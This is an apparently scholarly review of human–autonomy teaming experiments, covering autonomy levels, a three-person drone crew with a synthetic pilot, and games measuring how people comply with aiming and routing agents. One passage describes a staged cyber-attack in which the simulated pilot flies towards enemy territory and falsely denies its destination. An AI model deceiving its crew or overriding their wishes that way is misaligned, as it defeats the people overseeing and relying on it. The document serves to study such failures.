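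The best available count suggests that studies of highly autonomous teammates are not rare, though they should be if most researchers shared this expectation. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, found 76 articles on teams of people and autonomous agents. They classed agents at levels 5 and 6 as partially autonomous and agents at levels 7 to 10 as highly autonomous. Thirty-one articles had partially autonomous agents, 26 had highly autonomous ones, and 15 covered more than one level. The other four did not describe the agent well enough to classify it.

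So at least a third of the articles involved an agent at level 7 or above. But the review can't show whether such studies outnumber studies of aids, because O'Neill and colleagues excluded levels 1 to 4. They argued that people would be unlikely to see a machine as a teammate if it could only narrow down options or suggest one. That criterion would exclude most of the aids in alarm and recommendation experiments.

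The count also combines four levels, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 26 articles had an agent that ignored people altogether. Some of the agents may have had an override and others not. O'Neill and colleagues quote Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) description of level 7, in which the automation acts and informs the operator, who "cannot control the output". Drones whose labels a participant can change are below level 7 by that description, although they are at level 7 by the scale's usual wording.

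Fifteen articles compared agents at different levels of autonomy, and in 11 of them the more autonomous agent mainly did more tasks, without having more authority. In one convoy simulator, for example, the less autonomous agent kept the vehicles a safe distance apart. The more autonomous one also gave advice on routes, but it changed a route only when the human approved, which is level 5.

Thirty-one of the 76 articles in the sample came from a search of four prolific researchers' publications, so the counts may partly reflect the interests of a few laboratories. O'Neill and colleagues also left out physical robots, reasoning that a robot's body and presence might affect people in ways that a program on a screen would not.

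O'Neill's slide presentation about the review, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, lists the outcomes that researchers measured most often and the number of studies that used each.

| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Team or individual performance | 70 |
| Workload | 39 |
| Trust | 24 |
| Situation awareness | 23 |
| Coordination | 15 |
| Shared mental models | 6 |

The list doesn't include compliance. Some of these studies may have recorded it as part of coordination or performance, but a team's total score can't show whether people did what the agent asked. A team can score well either by following a good agent or by correcting the work of a bad one.

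These counts suggest that the gap lies between two bodies of research. The aid experiments measured compliance, while the team studies used agents with more authority but seldom measured compliance as a separate outcome.

Later reviews cover more studies but classify them differently. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and sorts them by phase of a team's life, from formation to improvement. It includes only studies in which people worked with "relatively autonomous" agents towards a shared goal, and excludes those in which people merely used an AI tool. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and sorts them by field and by the aspect of teamwork examined. Performance was again the most common aspect, followed by trust. Neither classification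 separates agents that people can overrule from those they can't. Another 2025 review, by Duan, Flathmann and colleagues, is about trust in autonomous teammates rather than compliance.

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* reviews systems that analyse healthcare data to support decisions, and it counts studies by individual level. The reviewers could place 24 of the studies on Sheridan's scale: three at level 4, ten at level 5, eleven at level 7 and none at level 8 or above. These systems aren't teammates and the review isn't about compliance, so the result shows only that designers in a different field have also tended to stop at level 7.

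### Other reasons for the gap

Rebensky and colleagues stated why they stopped at level 7. Most other explanations for the shortage of research are inferences from what researchers have written about related topics.

Judging from the methods of the aid experiments, one likely reason for the gap is that compliance is easiest to measure when people have a choice. In the four-drone experiment, participants in the advice condition had to choose a label for every target the drones found, whereas those in the veto condition could finish a mission without deciding on any labels, leaving no decisions to count. A researcher who wants a compliance rate therefore has good reason to choose an aid. But this can't explain the whole gap, because people's responses to an agent's requests can be measured at any level.

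Concerns about law and responsibility may also discourage researchers. Wang and colleagues write that letting AI act alone where the stakes are high raises "serious ethical, legal, and accountability concerns", and they name healthcare and aviation as areas where people must keep the final decision. They are arguing for keeping agents under supervision, so it is an inference that these concerns affect which experiments researchers run.

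The influence is plausible because so much of the research has a military purpose. Of the 76 articles that O'Neill and colleagues reviewed, 57 used simulations of military or emergency work. A military laboratory that expects to keep operators in charge of its drones has an obvious reason to study that arrangement. Rebensky and colleagues recommend that drones find the targets and that a person make the final decision about what each one is, particularly in military settings. They also cite advice from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information but give machines less authority over decisions when mistakes could be serious. These are researchers' judgements about what is safe and likely, and they don't establish what any law or military directive requires.

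Researchers may also have neglected the top of the scale because they believed the middle works best. Rebensky and colleagues report an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which people supervised several simulated drones. Performance improved more when the agent asked for consent before acting than under manual control or full autonomy, probably because manual control didn't reduce people's workload and full autonomy left them too poorly informed to step in when they had to. Rebensky and colleagues don't give this finding as their reason for stopping at level 7, so its effect on the field is again an inference.

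The finding doesn't hold everywhere. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that more autonomy generally led to better results, although they listed Ruff's experiment among the exceptions. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, participants reported a much lower workload under full automation than under manual or shared control. That result concerns effort rather than accuracy, and an agent that makes work easier can still lead people to miss its errors. In the four-drone experiment, the veto condition had both the lowest workload score and the most uncorrected labels. Even if middle levels do work best and designers should prefer them, the higher levels are still worth studying, because people's failure to notice errors there is part of what makes them worse.

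One reason experiments stop short of full autonomy is that capable agents are hard to build, which O'Neill and colleagues come close to saying. They trace the idea of machines as team players to the 1990s, but say that advances in AI and cognitive modelling have only recently made autonomous agents more accessible for experiments. An aid is much easier to build, because an experimenter can write all its right and wrong answers in advance.

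But cost is a poor explanation for the lack of level-10 agents in particular. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the machine, so nobody has to build the agent. An agent that ignores people is also easier to program than one that understands them, because it can follow a script. The expensive part is making the agent useful enough for people to accept it as a teammate.

Research ethics might also explain why researchers don't try such agents in real operations, although this is purely an inference. A participant who can't stop a faulty machine could be hurt or badly distressed. Ethics can't easily explain why simulations with such agents are missing too, because a wrong label on a simulated soldier harms nobody, and O'Neill describes the studies in the review as laboratory work with student teams, on simulated tasks with limited consequences.

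Finally, some definitions of teamwork exclude a level-10 agent. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, reserves the word "teaming" for collaboration in which the members depend on each other as much as possible and form a social bond. Wang and colleagues' definition includes continuing coordination and negotiation, and an agent that ignores people can't negotiate. Rebensky and colleagues adopted a "mixed-initiative" approach, in which agents announce their intentions and a human reviews and approves them. They therefore made human approval part of their idea of a good team before choosing which levels to test.

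Other researchers use definitions that would include such an agent. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, describes an AI teammate as technology "independent of human control" that collaborates with people. A committee of the US National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), noted that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. A level-10 agent can share a goal with its human partners and still refuse their instructions. Because definitions vary this much, they probably led some researchers to avoid level 10 without ruling it out for the whole field.

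### Whether anyone would deploy such an agent

The expectation that agents will be supervised is the most serious of these reasons. If it is correct, the gap may not matter, because nobody needs to know how people would treat an agent that no organisation will ever use. This is a fair reply if the agent is a weapon that cannot be stopped and its operator is the only person involved.

But an agent that one person supervises can be beyond another person's control. Suppose the drone operator leaves a wrong label uncorrected, and the map shows a clear road where there are enemy soldiers. The convoy's lead driver can't change the label and may not be able to reach the operator. He can follow the route, slow down to look for himself, or turn back. The drones are at level 7 for the operator, but they might as well be at level 10 for the driver, whose compliance matters at least as much as hers.

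An override can also be of little use. In the four-drone experiment, participants had five minutes to watch four camera feeds and check the labels, and they repaired only about a quarter of the errors. People have even less time to check agents that act faster, and military planners want faster decisions. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) describes a US plan to connect sensors from all the armed services to reduce the time for some combat decisions from days to hours.

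While designing a simulator for research on such teams, McCarthy and colleagues surveyed 12 colleagues with military experience about what it should include. They assumed that autonomous agents would eventually be able to act independently and work as people's peers. This planning assumption by one company shows that people preparing for military use of AI take more independent teammates seriously, but not that armed forces will give up their overrides. Outside the military, Wang and colleagues credit large language models with speeding up the development of agents that make their own decisions.

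Even an organisation that intends to keep every override has a reason to study agents without one, because it can't tell how much an override contributes unless it knows what people do without it. Rebensky and colleagues' veto condition would be a good starting point. For half the missions, an experimenter could remove the button for changing labels and leave everything else the same.

Participants would still choose the convoy's route, so the experimenter could have the drones label an enemy as friendly, making a dangerous route look clear on their map. A participant who saw the enemy on the live camera could either comply with the drones, sending the convoy down that route despite what she had seen, or work around them by choosing another.

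It isn't obvious which group would catch more errors. People with the button might watch more closely because they could do something about a mistake, or less closely because they expected to fix it later. If the two groups behaved alike, the button would do little to protect the convoy.

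## The synthetic pilot in a three-person drone crew

The synthetic teammate project puts two people in a crew with a software pilot, whereas people in the four-drone experiment supervised the machines from outside. The pilot needs information from both crewmates. Neither person has controls to fly the drone, and the pilot doesn't wait for approval before changing course. Researchers at Arizona State University and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute have run several experiments with such crews, including one in which the pilot failed on a fixed schedule. The pilot falls short of level 10, mainly because the crew could give it orders.

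### How the crew takes a photograph

The testbed imitates the ground control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. A crew usually has 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the name and type of each waypoint, with any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot sets the heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer adjusts the camera, agrees on an altitude and airspeed with the pilot, and tells the others when she has a good picture. In these experiments the crew communicated only by typed messages.

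The navigator has to send information first, then the pilot and the photographer negotiate, and finally the photographer sends feedback. If the photographer asks for a height without naming the target, and the navigator has just announced the next target, the pilot may apply the height to the wrong one.

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, summarise the timing at each target in one number:

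κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If they come 100, 160 and 220 seconds into the mission, κ is 120/60, or 2. If the feedback comes last, κ is above 1 when the information came before the negotiation and below 1 when the crew negotiated first. The values for successive targets show whether the crew's timing has settled into a pattern.

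### Who was flying the drone

In one experiment, the supposed software pilot was an ordinary participant. Cooke and her colleagues formed 20 three-person crews. They told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a computer, and in the other ten that the pilot was a person at another site.

The two groups of crews performed about equally well, averaging 256 and 259 out of 1,000. But people who had been told that the pilot was a computer rated it more highly as a team member and were keener to fly with it again. Their crews also made more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, nearly all from the navigator and the photographer. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a need to control a machine more than a person. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference in the average number of suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Only the way the difference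 varied across missions was significant, and only by a lenient threshold.

In an early report, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) observed that crews ignored the supposed computer and wrote to it tersely. But in the final count, crews with a supposed computer sent slightly more messages than the others, about 109 per mission against 102, though this difference wasn't significant either.

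It is also unclear how many participants believed that the pilot was synthetic. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent said yes. Cooke and colleagues think the question prompted many of these answers. If the suspicions were real, the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a machine.

In a later experiment, the pilot was a real program. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory and other mental processes. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read messages, requested missing information and flew the drone. It had trouble with the variety of ordinary English, so the researchers gave the navigator and the photographer example sentences to follow.

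The researchers went back to a human pilot for the experiment with scheduled failures. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a trained experimenter in another room imitated the program's limited vocabulary. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) also used a hidden experimenter as the pilot.

A hidden person can make the same mistake at the same target for every crew, so the crews' responses can be compared. Such a study can show how people respond to behaviour they attribute to a machine, but not whether a real agent would behave that way.

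The real program had an unplanned failure in 4 of its 50 missions. It stopped interacting with the crew, even though they were sending clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from these missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That was reasonable for comparing performance, but these were the only missions in which a real program ignored its crew altogether, and their report doesn't describe what the people did when the pilot stopped responding.

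### A pilot that volunteered little

The researchers compared ten crews that had the software pilot with ten that had a novice human pilot and ten that had an experienced one. The experienced pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

| Average | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
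| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The crews with the software pilot scored about as well as those with a novice, and the difference between 293 and 249 was not significant. But the crews with the software pilot were less efficient at each target, and their scores fell from the first mission to the last.

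The program flew well enough with simple programs in the other two roles, scoring 889 in 120 test runs, more than the novice human pilots later scored. With human crewmates it scored 608, which suggests that its main weakness was in working with people.

Cooke and colleagues call sending information before anyone asks "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". Good crews push more as they gain experience, because their members learn what the others will need. The software pilot requested the information it needed to fly, but it pushed fewer status updates than human pilots did and didn't anticipate what its crewmates would want to know.

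Crews with human pilots also asked fewer questions about each other's status as they gained experience. In novice crews the average fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In crews with the software pilot it barely changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign of immature coordination, but these crews asked so few questions from the start that the number had little room to fall.

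The synthetic pilot's passivity may have spread to its human teammates. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reports that *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) noted that the people in these crews also seemed to become less anticipatory. If so, an agent can change how people work without asking them for anything, and a study that counted only responses to the agent's requests would miss the effect.

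### Rigid, unstable and metastable crews

The researchers also analysed how each crew's timing changed over a session. They describe crews with the software pilot as rigid, meaning that they kept nearly the same timing whatever happened. They call novice crews unstable, because small differences in timing grew and no pattern lasted. Crews with the experienced pilot were, in their terms, metastable, meaning that they had a recognisable pattern but could depart from it when circumstances changed.

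One measure they estimate from the series of κ values is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which indicates whether two stretches of coordination that start similar become more alike or diverge. In a conference talk, Cooke (2019) showed one sample crew of each kind, with exponents of −0.04 for the software pilot, 0.02 for the novice and 0.05 for the experienced pilot. An exponent of −0.04 means that a small difference shrinks by about 4 per cent at each step, while 0.05 means that it grows by about 5 per cent.

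On this measure, crews with the software pilot were the most stable, but crews with an experienced pilot were on average no more stable than novice crews. The contrast between "unstable" and "metastable" comes from a measure called determinism, calculated from when each member sent messages. It is higher when stretches of the record repeat earlier ones. Determinism was highest in crews with the software pilot, lower in crews with the experienced pilot, and lowest in novice crews.

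Those crews also scored best, so Cooke described a "sweet spot" between too much stability and too little. But the experienced pilot knew the task well and had a script for good communication. Either advantage could have raised the scores directly and produced the metastable timing as a by-product.

### The failure experiment

The experiment with scheduled failures had 22 crews, each with two participants and the hidden experimenter. Each crew flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures, and each of the others had one display failure and one pilot failure. The last mission also included a simulated cyber-attack on the pilot. The success rates in the table come from *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues.

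| Failure | What happened | How the crew could overcome it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | The pilot's or the photographer's screen lost flight information | Send the missing information to that person | 65% |
| Pilot | The pilot misunderstood all or part of a message about a waypoint, or left before the photographer had her picture | Repeat the information, or send the pilot back | 64% |
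| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied that this was its destination | Report it to "intelligence", played by an experimenter | 41% |

Each crew met nine pilot failures. If a crew reached all of its 110 to 120 targets, the pilot failed at about 8 per cent of them. That would make the pilot roughly 92 per cent reliable, about as reliable as Rebensky and colleagues' drones were at labelling targets.

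Over the ten missions, crews became better at handling display failures but worse at handling pilot failures. General tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected both. Cooke suggested that handling display failures depends on coordination, which improves with practice, while handling pilot failures depends more on attitudes and trust. In her analysis, crews that overcame pilot failures were quick to change how they used their controls, while crews that overcame display failures took longer to reorganise their communication.

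However, the mix of pilot failures also changed. The pilot left early in one of the three failures in the first session and in three of the six in the second. If leaving early was harder to correct than a misunderstanding, the success rate would have fallen even without any change in attitudes.

To see what the more successful crews did differently, Lematta divided 19 of the crews into three groups by performance and counted messages whose content, sender or recipient was new for that crew, leaving out routine ones about targets. The high-performing crews sent about 46 new messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the low-performing crews 36. The difference between the high and middle groups was significant by the lenient standard he chose, but the difference between the high and low groups was not. Trying out new ways of communicating may have helped some crews, but it wasn't enough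 for all of them.

### What happened to trust

The navigator and the photographer answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth and tenth missions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, with declines in high-, medium- and low-performing crews. McNeese and colleagues contradict themselves about which end of the scale means more trust, but they consistently interpret the change as a loss of trust.

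The researchers suggest that bad experiences with the pilot in the first session carried over into the second. That is plausible, but every crew experienced the failures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failures from the effect of more time with the pilot. A comparison group whose pilot never failed would have shown how much trust people lose anyway.

The paper's headline finding, that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than the others did, depends on one of 25 questions, which asked people whether they would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Someone could be willing to do that without being confident that the pilot will fly to the right place. Low-performing crews averaged 3.31 on this question, medium ones 4.35 and high ones 3.79, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. On the 25 questions combined, the three groups did not differ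 significantly.

High- and low-performing crews differed more clearly in how much the two people trusted each other. When asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their human crewmate, low-performing crews averaged 4.0 and high-performing ones 2.5. McNeese and colleagues leave open whether low trust caused poor performance or the reverse.

Crews as a whole were warier of the pilot than of each other. They rated their wish to monitor it at 4.18 on average, compared with 3.30 for their human crewmate. But their behaviour can't be inferred from these answers, because the navigator had to keep sending the pilot waypoints whatever she thought of it.

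### Orders and requests

The pilot in all these experiments took instructions. In the failure experiment, the photographer's model sentences included "Go faster" and "Go back to H-area" (H-area was one of the targets). Raters gave a crew the lowest mark for teamwork if it skipped a waypoint and nobody tried to overrule the decision. The crew had no button to turn the drone round, but they could usually turn it round by sending a message.

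The failure in which the pilot left early is therefore especially informative. The photographer could override the pilot by sending it back, or she could give up the picture and prepare for the next target, which would have been a form of compliance. Counting how often crews did each would have measured compliance when people can overrule an agent, but McNeese and colleagues report one success rate for all pilot failures, including misunderstandings.

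The pilot also made requests, so people could comply with it in the narrower sense. In her talk, Cooke showed an extract from the message record of a crew with the software pilot. It contains three requests to the navigator, one for the effective radius of a waypoint and two for the name of the next waypoint. The navigator answered them after about 32, 56 and 140 seconds. Before giving the last answer, the navigator sent a speed limit for a target that she had already named.

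Three requests are far too few to support a conclusion, but they show that the testbed recorded the data needed to calculate what share of the pilot's requests people answered, how quickly they did so, and whether they became slower after the pilot had made mistakes. Cooke and colleagues, Lematta, and McNeese and colleagues report none of these figures. The closest measure they report is the number of repeated requests, since someone who has to ask twice probably didn't get what she wanted the first time. But this number includes requests by everyone in the crew, and the pilot might repeat a question because it had misunderstood the answer.

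Even a high response rate would be weak evidence of compliance if the crew could not get the picture without answering. A better test would use requests that people could refuse and still get the picture, such as a question about a waypoint they had already described in full.

### How close the crew came to level 10

The synthetic pilot is a much more convincing teammate than the drones that Rebensky and colleagues' participants supervised. It had its own role and relied on the other crew members for information, and they needed it for every picture. In the failure experiment, it was also imperfect in a controlled way. It acted without approval, but the crew could normally overrule it by message, so it had only half of level 10's defining feature. The researchers recorded a lot of behaviour but did not report compliance as a separate measure.

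The synthetic pilot came closer to full autonomy during the cyber-attack, when it pursued a destination the crew didn't want and gave them false information about it. The crew's remedy was to bypass the pilot and contact intelligence, which would abort the mission, so someone outside the crew could still override the pilot. McNeese and colleagues don't say whether the pilot would have obeyed an order to turn back.

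Thirteen of the 22 crews failed to overcome the attack, even though the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden waypoint during training and told the navigator what to do if the drone headed there. Each crew faced the attack only once. The accounts differ on whether it began 10 or 20 minutes before the mission ended, so some crews may have had little time to notice it.

The 13 crews may have failed for different reasons. Some may have relied on the pilot and not watched the drone's position. Others may have seen the drone turn and believed the pilot's denial. Still others may have argued with the pilot until time ran out, which would not be compliance. Lematta's crews sent about 45 new messages in this mission, compared with 26 to 32 in each of the five before it, which suggests that many of them noticed something unusual. The content of those messages would show whether they were questioning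 the pilot or accepting its account.

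## Aiming and routing agents that act until the human corrects them

The synthetic pilot's crew could overrule it only by sending a message, and the researchers did not report how often the crew tried. In one computer game, an agent aims a gun, and in another, an agent draws routes for spaceships. Both agents act without waiting for approval, so the games show how people respond to an agent's actions, not just its advice. Players can overrule either agent by hand at any moment, and researchers recorded how much they did so.

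### An agent that aims

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) had 30 people play a game in which they defended cities against falling missiles. The player steers a crosshair and fires projectiles, which explode where she aimed and destroy any missile within a small circle. An agent can also aim the crosshair at missiles without asking, and the player can take over whenever she likes. The researchers let only the player fire, to make complacency less likely.

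Participants played first without an agent and then with five agents in varying order. They played three 90-second rounds with each. A new missile appeared every four seconds in the first round, every two seconds in the second and every second in the third. Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 11 after each round and filled in a workload questionnaire at the end of the session.

Because an aim can be off by any distance, whereas an alarm is either right or wrong, Daronnat and colleagues set reliability through the size of the aiming error. They added a random offset to each aim, and a wider spread of offsets made the agent miss more often. In test runs without people, the accurate agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles and the inaccurate ones about 30 per cent. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

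Predictable and unpredictable agents differed in the pattern of their errors. A predictable agent's aim was always biased in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, with some random variation added. An unpredictable agent had only the random variation, so its errors had no consistent direction.

A small calculation shows why the pattern could matter even when accuracy is the same. Suppose that, along one dimension, an agent's aim is off by a constant b plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. Its average squared error is

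b² + σ².

An agent with a constant error of 30 pixels and a σ of 10 has an average squared error of 1,000. An agent with no constant error and a σ of about 32 has nearly the same average. But a player who has learned the first agent's constant error can allow for it, which reduces the average squared error to 100. She can't do this with the second agent, because its past errors don't help her predict the next one.

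The table gives averages over the three rounds. One passage in the paper swaps the labels of the accurate and inaccurate agents, but the results make sense only as labeled here.

| Agent | Missiles hit | Player's control time (seconds per round) | Workload score | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Accurate, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
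| Accurate, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |

With the accurate agents, predictability made a significant difference on every measure. Players hit more missiles with the predictable agent than with the unpredictable one, controlled the crosshair for half as long, and reported less work and more trust. They also hit more than players without an agent, who hit 64 per cent, and more than the agent without a player, which hit about 70 per cent. With the unpredictable agent, players hit barely more than it did alone.

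Players may have achieved this by learning when the predictable agent's aim was good enough to fire. They destroyed 0.60 missiles per shot with it, compared with 0.53 with the unpredictable agent. They can't have done it by correcting the constant error on every shot, because they moved the crosshair less with the predictable agent. Part of the advantage could also come from the predictable agent aiming slightly better. A test found no significant difference in the agents' accuracy, but that doesn't prove they were equally accurate.

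Predictability helped much less when the agent was inaccurate. Players trusted both inaccurate agents equally, and the predictable one reduced workload only a little. This may be because players with an inaccurate agent had in effect gone back to aiming by themselves. They moved the crosshair for 24 or 28 seconds per round, compared with about 25 seconds for players without an agent.

Even so, players hit slightly fewer missiles with the inaccurate agents than without an agent, although the difference was significant only for the unpredictable one. They had played without an agent first, so practice would, if anything, have raised their later scores with the agents. A likely reason for the lower scores is that the agent kept moving the crosshair and players had to move it back. In the shape-judging experiment by Zhang and colleagues, useless advice slowed people down, but they didn't have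 to undo anything.

Control time correlated with trust at −0.80, more strongly than compliance did in the collision experiments. But Daronnat and colleagues calculated this correlation across all five agents, from one that never missed to two that missed most of the time. Nearly everyone would trust the perfect agent and leave it alone, and distrust the inaccurate ones and take over. So the correlation doesn't show that, among people working with the same agent, those who trust it more correct it less.

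The researchers also report that a statistical model combining control time, scores, difficulty, workload, age and gender accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in trust. That figure warrants caution because, in the same analysis, control time alone accounted for only 8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with such a strong correlation.

### Mistakes, lapses and slips

Agents that fail equally often can also fail in different ways. *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, 2021) describes a second laboratory study with the missile game, in which one agent made mistakes, another lapses and another slips. Like the first study, it examined performance, reliance, trust and workload.

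The psychology of human error distinguishes between mistakes, slips and lapses. A mistake is a wrong intention, as when an agent in a missile game chooses the wrong target. A slip is a right intention badly carried out, as when the agent chooses the right missile but aims beside it. A lapse is a failure to act, as when the agent leaves a dangerous missile alone.

For studying compliance, the important distinction is between lapses and the other two kinds of error. If the agent aims beside a missile and the player fires without adjusting the crosshair, she complies by accepting the agent's action. If the agent leaves a missile alone (a lapse) and the player also ignores it because she assumes the agent is handling it, she relies on the agent by accepting its inaction. This distinction resembles the one between false alarms and misses in warning systems. Control time doesn't separate the two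 cases, because a second spent correcting a bad aim counts the same as a second spent on a missile the agent never aimed at.

Daronnat recommends that designers consider prioritising an agent's transparency and consistency over its reliability. The first study supports this only in part. Predictability raised trust by 1.5 points, and only for accurate agents. Accuracy raised trust by 4.1 points for unpredictable agents and 5.7 for predictable ones. A designer with a 30 per cent reliable agent would do better to improve its aim than to make its errors consistent.

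### An agent that draws routes

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology used a tablet game called Space Navigator to study people and agents working together. A coloured spaceship appears every two seconds, and the player draws a route with her finger to the planet of the same colour. She earns 100 points for each ship that arrives and loses 100 for each ship in a collision. Ships also gain points by passing through bonuses and lose them in no-fly zones.

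The agent also draws routes, but it doesn't account for other ships, bonuses or no-fly zones. The player can redraw any of its routes, so she still has work to do even when the agent sends every ship to the right planet.

*Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams* (Boubin and Rusnock, 2017) used data from 36 people who played with three versions of the agent. If the player hadn't given a ship a route within two seconds, the agent drew one. One version imitated the player's earlier routes, another drew straight lines, and the third drew wavy curves that didn't always reach the planet.

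Boubin and Rusnock define compliance as accepting the automation's actions and reliance as accepting its non-action. In the game, these become two rates:

Compliance rate = agent's routes that the player left unchanged / all the agent's routes

Reliance rate = ships that got their first route from the agent / all ships that got a route

If the agent draws 80 routes and the player redraws 16 of them, her compliance rate is 80 per cent. If she drew the first route herself for 20 other ships, her reliance rate is also 80 per cent.

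| Agent's routes | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Like the player's own | 79.3% | 69.5% |
| Straight lines | 76.3% | 66.3% |
| Wavy curves | 63.8% | 59.5% |

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of ships that flew on a route the agent drew and the player did not change. This share is about 55 per cent with the imitating agent, 51 per cent with straight lines and 38 per cent with curves.

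Players complied significantly less with the wavy curves than with either of the other styles. The wavy curves sometimes missed the planet, which made them less reliable as well as less predictable, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of predictability as the missile game does. Compliance did not differ significantly between straight lines and imitations, so the experiment provides little evidence that people prefer an agent that works as they do.

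Players also don't always redraw a route because they think the agent made an error. A route to the right planet may cross another ship's path, and Boubin and Rusnock point out that a player who wants a high score should not comply every time. As the screen filled with ships, compliance with the straight lines fell, which the researchers attribute to the lines crossing near the centre and making collisions more likely. Compliance with the other two styles rose, perhaps because players no longer had time to redraw. So a high compliance rate can mean that players approve of the agent's work or that they are too busy to change it.

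### Lowering the agent's reliability

*Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust* (Hillesheim, 2017) reports a later experiment that varied the agent's reliability, which the experiment behind these rates did not. It used the same game and 48 new participants, mostly students. The agent drew a straight line as soon as each ship appeared, and its errors sent ships to planets of the wrong colour. Each person played two four-minute games at 100 per cent reliability, then two at each of four lower levels in random order, then two more at 100 per cent.

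Hillesheim had first built a computer model of the game from the earlier players' data, assuming that people would redraw wrong routes much as they redrew any others. The table compares the model's predictions with the scores people got. Another table in the thesis gives somewhat lower predictions for the reduced levels.

| Agent's reliability | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,202 | 6,435 |
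| 95% | 5,842 | 6,436 |
| 90% | 5,273 | 6,184 |
| 80% | 4,049 | 5,717 |
| 70% | 2,943 | 5,406 |

The model predicted that the score would fall by more than half between 100 and 70 per cent reliability, but the actual drop was only 16 per cent. People made up for all the errors at 95 per cent reliability and for many of them below that. Reliability accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in scores, so other influences, including differences between players, mattered much more.

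An earlier version of the model suggested that an agent must be more than about 91 per cent reliable to be better than no agent, a much stricter limit than the 70 per cent researchers often give for aids. The experiment doesn't support this. It had no games without an agent, but the earlier players averaged 5,027 points in five minutes on their own, or about 1,000 a minute. With a 70 per cent reliable agent, the later players scored about 1,350 a minute. The comparison is rough because the players and some details of the game differed, but it gives no sign that the agent hindered them.

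Players estimated the agent's reliability at 53 per cent, although it averaged 89 per cent over the experiment. Hillesheim treats this estimate as a measure of trust, but it may instead show that players and researchers defined errors differently. The researchers counted a straight route that ended at the right planet as correct even if it led to a collision, for which a player could reasonably blame the agent.

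Women's estimates were about 12 points lower than men's, after allowing for workload, education and the agent's actual reliability. College graduates gave estimates about 12 points higher than other participants, but there were only four of them, so that result is very uncertain.

### Redrawing as compliance and as its opposite

Hillesheim also sorted the participants into three types by how many routes they redrew per game and how much this number varied between reliability levels.

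| Hillesheim's label | People | Average redraws per game | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance | 27 | 76 | 31 |
| Reduced compliance | 13 | 50 | 28 |
| Flexible compliance | 8 | 42 | 51 |

The largest group, labelled "high compliance", changed the agent's routes the most. Hillesheim took the meaning of compliance from research on alarms and gave redrawing a route as an example of responding to a signal. Boubin and Rusnock count redrawing a route as a failure to comply, which would make this group the least compliant. Their definition better suits an agent that acts until corrected, because a player who replaces the agent's route has refused to accept what it did.

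Most of the redraws can't have been simple corrections of wrong routes. About 120 ships appear in a four-minute game, and the agent is wrong 11 per cent of the time on average, so it would send at most about 13 ships to the wrong planet. Even the group that redrew least changed 42 routes per game. Players must have made many changes to avoid collisions or collect bonuses, or changed the same ship's route more than once.

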